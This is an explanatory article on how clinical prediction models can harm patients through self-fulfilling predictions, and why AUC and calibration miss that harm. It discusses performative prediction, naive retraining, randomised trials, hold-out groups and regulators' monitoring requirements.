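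Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider rules that give a treatment when the predicted chance of an outcome is above a threshold. They call a model harmful to a group if that group can expect worse outcomes under the new rule than under the old policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This technical definition includes some harmless models, such as one that gets an effective treatment to patients with a good outlook, or one that changes nothing.

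The proof makes strong assumptions. The model must use a single feature with two values, such as robust or frail. The old policy must have treated either everyone or no one, the new rule must treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients must stay the same. Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. Someone who knows the old policy and the new rule can therefore use the change in AUC to work out whether the model did harm.

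| New rule | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The top row shows the hospital that stopped treating frail patients. The AUC rose because the patients who no longer received the drug had even worse outcomes, compared with the other patients, than before.

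These conditions do not include the model's accuracy before deployment, so a strong result in a validation study does not rule out harm. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A hospital can move from one row to another without changing the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, imagines a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to use it to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation, but places are limited, so the hospital reserves them for the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as the tool predicted.

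The table rarely applies exactly to real hospitals. Most already treat frail patients less than robust ones, and the proof does not cover old policies of that kind. The AUC can also change because a hospital starts admitting different patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to look back at models that hospitals adopted without proper testing.

### Withdrawing a model that works

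The opposite mistake is to withdraw a helpful model because its accuracy has fallen. Suppose the hospital had never used the drug, and 70 robust and 30 frail patients survived. It then adopts a model that predicts death and starts treating the frail patients, who are at higher risk. Now 50 frail patients survive, 20 more than before.

- Nobody treated: ½ × 70/100 + ½ × 70/100 = 0.70
- Only frail patients treated: ½ × 70/120 + ½ × 50/80 = 0.60

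The drug has brought the two groups' risks of death closer together, which makes it harder to tell who will die. If the hospital withdrew any model whose AUC fell below 0.65, it would withdraw this one and lose the 20 lives it saves.

### What calibration reveals

Calibration fails in the harmful example, where the model predicted 50% survival for frail patients but 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on past records and stays calibrated after deployment, then for every group, either the treatment has not changed or it makes no difference. A model calibrated on past records predicts what happens under past treatment, so if the hospital starts or stops giving an effective treatment, outcomes move away from the prediction.

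Under these assumptions, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has brought no benefit, although steady calibration is usually taken as a sign of success.

The result is less reliable for models with many inputs, because patients with the same score can differ in how they respond to treatment. Withdrawing a drug from 100 people with a predicted survival of 50% might kill ten and save ten others who would have died from its side effects. Fifty would still survive, as predicted, even though the decision changed the outcome for 20 people.

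The direction of an error matters more than its size. If frail patients do worse than predicted and nothing else has changed, the hospital should suspect that the new rule is the cause. But many proposals for monitoring medical AI treat any loss of accuracy as a reason to update the model.

### Retraining on the harm

If the developers retrain the model on the hospital's latest records, it predicts the survival rates in those records, which are 75% for robust patients and 30% for frail patients. The update then appears to have worked by both of the usual measures. Calibration is perfect again, and the AUC is still 0.73 because the order of the two groups has not changed.

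The retrained model rates frail patients as even worse candidates for the drug, 30 points below the threshold instead of 10. If the hospital later lowered the threshold to 40%, the original model would restore their treatment, but the retrained one would not. The latest records include no frail patients who took the drug, so they contain no evidence that survival could be higher than 30%.

### Predictions that shape their own data

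In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they judge a model by its performative risk, its average error on the data that its use produces. A model is performatively stable if retraining on those data gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

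The retrained hospital model is stable, but so are other models. Suppose two hospitals have the same patients and drug. One has always treated everyone, and the other has recently stopped treating the frail. Each trains a model on its own records and then treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 40%.

| | Always treated everyone | Stopped treating the frail |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, robust | 75% | 75% |
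| Predicted survival, frail | 50% | 30% |
| Patients above the threshold | Everyone | Robust only |
| Survivors out of 200 | 125 | 105 |
| Average squared error | 0.219 | 0.199 |

Both models are calibrated, and retraining would not change either one. The hospitals differ only in their history, but for every 200 patients treated, 20 more die at one hospital than at the other.

Choosing the optimal model makes matters worse if "optimal" means most accurate. The second hospital's model has the lower error because an outcome with a 30% chance is easier to predict than one with an even chance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. The second hospital's model meets that aim. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that developers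 can choose an objective that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate predictions. Counting survivors, for example, would select the first hospital's model.

Perdomo also settled the old social science question of whether anyone can make valid predictions about people who react to them. Calibrated predictions always exist, and an algorithm can find them efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect outcomes. But Perdomo shows that they can be almost useless, because a model can be calibrated for every group and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different model would have produced outcomes that were much easier to predict.

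### How retraining settles down

A model's influence on outcomes can also build up gradually. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same equations can describe patients. In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size have survival rates of 60% and 40% before anyone uses a model. Doctors then try a little harder for patients with a good forecast, so actual survival rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point of predicted survival above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

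The first model predicts 60% survival for one group and 40% for the other, and real survival becomes 62.5% and 37.5%. A retrained model predicts those figures, and survival moves to about 63.1% and 36.9%. With further retraining, it settles at about 63.3% and 36.7%. Every model was nearly right, but each of the early ones slightly widened the survival gap between the groups. A model that predicted 70% and 30% would have the lowest performative risk, because exaggerating the difference makes outcomes more predictable.

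Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if, among other conditions, a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. A treatment threshold can violate that condition. With a threshold of 60%, for example, everyone in a group may lose treatment at once if the group's predicted survival drops from 61% to 59%.

Recent work has relaxed the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability without them. Over time, these algorithms predict about as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when a model's influence is very strong, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model and the training method penalises large predictions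 enough to damp the feedback.

Hardt's analysis also offers a way to measure how much a model's predictions influence survival. In the gradual example, successive models predict 60%, 62.5% and about 63.1% for the stronger group. The second increase is a quarter of the first, so a quarter of each prediction feeds back into survival. An analyst can use that fraction to recover the original 60%. The method works only if the influence stays constant between updates and grows in proportion to the prediction, so it does not suit a hospital with a sharp cut-off. It also recovers only what would happen without the model, while a doctor deciding about chemotherapy still needs to know what would happen without the treatment.

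### When a warning prevents the outcome

A prediction of a bad outcome can also help prevent that outcome if it leads to more care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of hospital readmission predictions, which can prompt extra help that keeps patients from being readmitted. An effective readmission model may therefore look inaccurate, because the readmissions it predicted didn't happen.

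Updating such a model can be dangerous. Suppose a patient's risk of an emergency admission is 50% without preventive care and 10% with it, and doctors provide the care when the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so doctors provide the care and the risk falls to 10%. A model trained on the new records predicts 10%, so doctors stop the care and the risk returns to 50%. The next model predicts 50% again.

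Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this problem for care that increases smoothly with predicted risk. They use "naive updating" to mean fitting a new model to records that the old one has influenced, then replacing the old one with it. Repeated naive updates can converge or swing between two values indefinitely.

Convergence is not necessarily good either. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with the same risks, 50% untreated and 10% treated, whose doctors adjust the amount of treatment to the score. The score might stabilize at 30%, because doctors respond to that score with moderate treatment, which brings the risk to 30%. But the patient's untreated risk of 50% would have justified more treatment.

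Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of building models can produce a worse result in practice, because the earlier model has already changed the records. A hospital might then reject the better method.

### Randomising access to the model

The most direct test is to give the model to some clinicians and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients by randomising their doctors, wards or hospitals. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but a doctor who sees the model's scores for half of them may start to judge the other half in the same way. The Pennsylvania trial of prompts to oncologists used a variant in which clinics introduced the prompts in a random order.

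In the harmful example, such a trial would find that 62.5% of patients whose doctors had no model survived, compared with 52.5% of those whose doctors had it. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 380 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so a cluster trial would need about twice as many if each doctor had 50 patients and differences between doctors accounted for 2% of the variation in survival.

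Smaller effects take far more patients to detect. A difference of two percentage points would require about 9,300 patients in each arm, before any allowance for clustering. A single hospital could not run that trial in a reasonable time, and the developers might replace the model before the trial ended.

The investigators should also plan to report frail patients separately, because including robust patients halves the apparent effect. The result would apply only to the rule the trial tested. If the hospital later moved the threshold or used the score for a new purpose, as in the knee example, it would have to evaluate the effect again.

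Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that takes place before anyone trains a model. Investigators assign predictions to people at random, regardless of their real prospects, and see whether outcomes differ between those with a good prediction and those with a bad one. Any reliable difference must come from the predictions. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

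*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the chances of the outcome after each prediction. If frail patients had a 50% chance of survival after a good forecast and 30% after a bad one, *N* would be about 46. That gives only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance would require an *N* of about 90. If the chances of survival were 50% and 48%, *N* would be about 4,800. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where the effect is too small to detect with the number of people available.

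Their simple version also assumes that a prediction affects everyone equally, so it could fail to detect a forecast that helps some patients and harms others. The larger problem is ethical, as they acknowledge. No ethics committee is likely to let researchers tell doctors at random that a patient will die when the doctors might respond by withdrawing life support. Randomising who sees a real forecast is much easier to defend.

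### Holding some patients out

A model may stay in use for years after its trial ends. Liley and colleagues suggested keeping a permanent hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so doctors treat them without it. Developers can train the next version on these patients' records, which the current model has not influenced.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large the group should be. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. The total cost is:

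total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

In this formula, *N* is the number of patients and *n* is the number held out. The term *k*₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. Cost can be measured in deaths, illnesses or money.

The paper applies the formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin helps to prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the group held out from the score was 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, although the calculation relied partly on synthetic data. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. Based on the paper's figures, going without the score would lead to between 17 and 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,271 women. The best size grows more slowly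 than the population, so a larger health service could hold out a smaller share.

A hold-out group is hard to justify to the patients in it, who go without a helpful tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, everyone usually gets a worse model. They accept that a hold-out group is unsuitable where leaving even one person without a score would be intolerable, and easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

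They assume that the score helps. In the harmful two-group example, the held-out patients are better off, because frail people among them still get the drug and 50% survive. A hospital cannot know which group is better off until it has tested a model that limits treatment, which is a good reason to choose the groups at random.

A hold-out group can therefore also detect harm. The hospital would have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in survival from 50% to 30% if it compared about 50 held-out frail patients with a much larger number who had scores. A hospital that held out only 2.6% of its patients would need nearly 2,000 frail patients to get 50 in the hold-out group.

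Hold-out groups have two limitations. Doctors may pick up patterns from the model's predictions and apply them to held-out patients, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning those patients to separate clinicians where that is ethical. The group's outcomes also reflect doctors' own pessimism, which is part of ordinary care. If doctors already withdraw life support too early, a model trained on held-out patients will learn from the resulting deaths.

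### Recording treatment and overrides

Hospitals that reject hold-out groups could try to correct for the model's influence by recording what doctors did after seeing each score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) sets out conditions under which analysts need not withhold scores from any patient to estimate the effect of deploying a system, or to retrain a model to predict what risk would be without the system.

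Suppose that after the hospital restricts the drug, doctors override the rule for 20 of the 100 frail patients, and 14 of the 20 survive. The drug raises survival among frail patients as a whole to 50%, but these 20 did better because doctors chose the strongest. An analyst who looked only at the overrides might conclude that the figure for all frail patients is 70%. If each doctor had written down a reason, such as "walks two miles a day", the analyst could at least check whether the treated patients were stronger than the rest.

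For the same reason, patients whose scores called for treatment but who did not get it cannot simply serve as a hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that records can ever fully solve the problem, because even when a hospital records a decision, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced it.

Even so, checking treatment records costs much less than running a trial, and it can reveal a problem early. A sharp drop in the share of frail patients who get the drug would show up within weeks, long before the hospital could measure one-year survival.

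### Following outcomes by group

A hospital can also compare how each group of patients fares before and after it adopts a model, which requires no randomisation and withholds nothing from anyone. In the example, this comparison would show the fall in frail patients' survival from 50% to 30%, which the AUC does not reflect.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think such monitoring may be worthwhile, but they warn that other things change at the same time. If a better antibiotic had raised survival among frail patients by 20 points in the same year, the figures would have stayed at 50%, hiding the harm. If a nearby hospital had closed and sent its sickest patients to this one, a harmless model might have seemed to cause deaths. Comparing results with those of similar hospitals that do not use the model helps with both problems, though less reliably than a trial.

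The hospital also has to choose the right groups in advance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a model might harm people who share a characteristic it does not use as an input, such as living alone. A hospital that divided patients by the model's own categories would miss this harm.

Following patients for long enough is also difficult. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) describes developers watching for drift and unstable performance, while the organisations that adopt a product check its safety in daily use. It treats tracking patients' health outcomes as a long-term ideal and names data held in separate systems as an obstacle. Someone who is refused chemotherapy at one hospital may die at home or in another hospital, and the first hospital may never learn of it.

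### What regulators ask developers to monitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers update medical AI after approval without seeking approval each time, if they described the updates in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guiding principles also call for monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed these principles in a 2025 paper and found that the monitoring seemed to centre on predictive performance.

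They found the same emphasis in a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines, but most prognostic software in Europe is regulated as a medical device. The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre in April 2025 that regulation around the world still focused mainly on performance, and called randomised trials the gold standard. He added that the NHS did not yet use outcome prediction models very widely.

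A performance test would not have stopped the harmful update in the two-group example. The retrained model was perfectly calibrated and had a higher AUC than the original had before deployment. A developer could have made both of these requirements in a change control plan, met them and released the update.

Liley and colleagues called an early version of the FDA's approach "potentially seriously flawed" because it allowed updates without dealing with the bias they cause. At the time, European rules treated each updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. That was slower and more expensive, but it gave developers a chance to test the update on patients the old model had not influenced.

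Regulation can also lead hospitals to leave their rule unstated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues report that in the United Kingdom, a score that prescribes a particular action counts as a medical device, so developers offer many scores for information only. Doctors remain free to disagree with the score, but nobody has to write down what they do when it is 30%, and without that an evaluator has no stated policy to test.

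A change control plan could instead require evidence about patients before each update. For example, it could require a comparison of survival between frail people whose doctors saw the score and frail people in a hold-out group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how to specify safe monitoring and updates in advance. The plan would have to set the size of the hold-out group, the length of follow-up, and the difference in survival that would make the hospital stop using the model.
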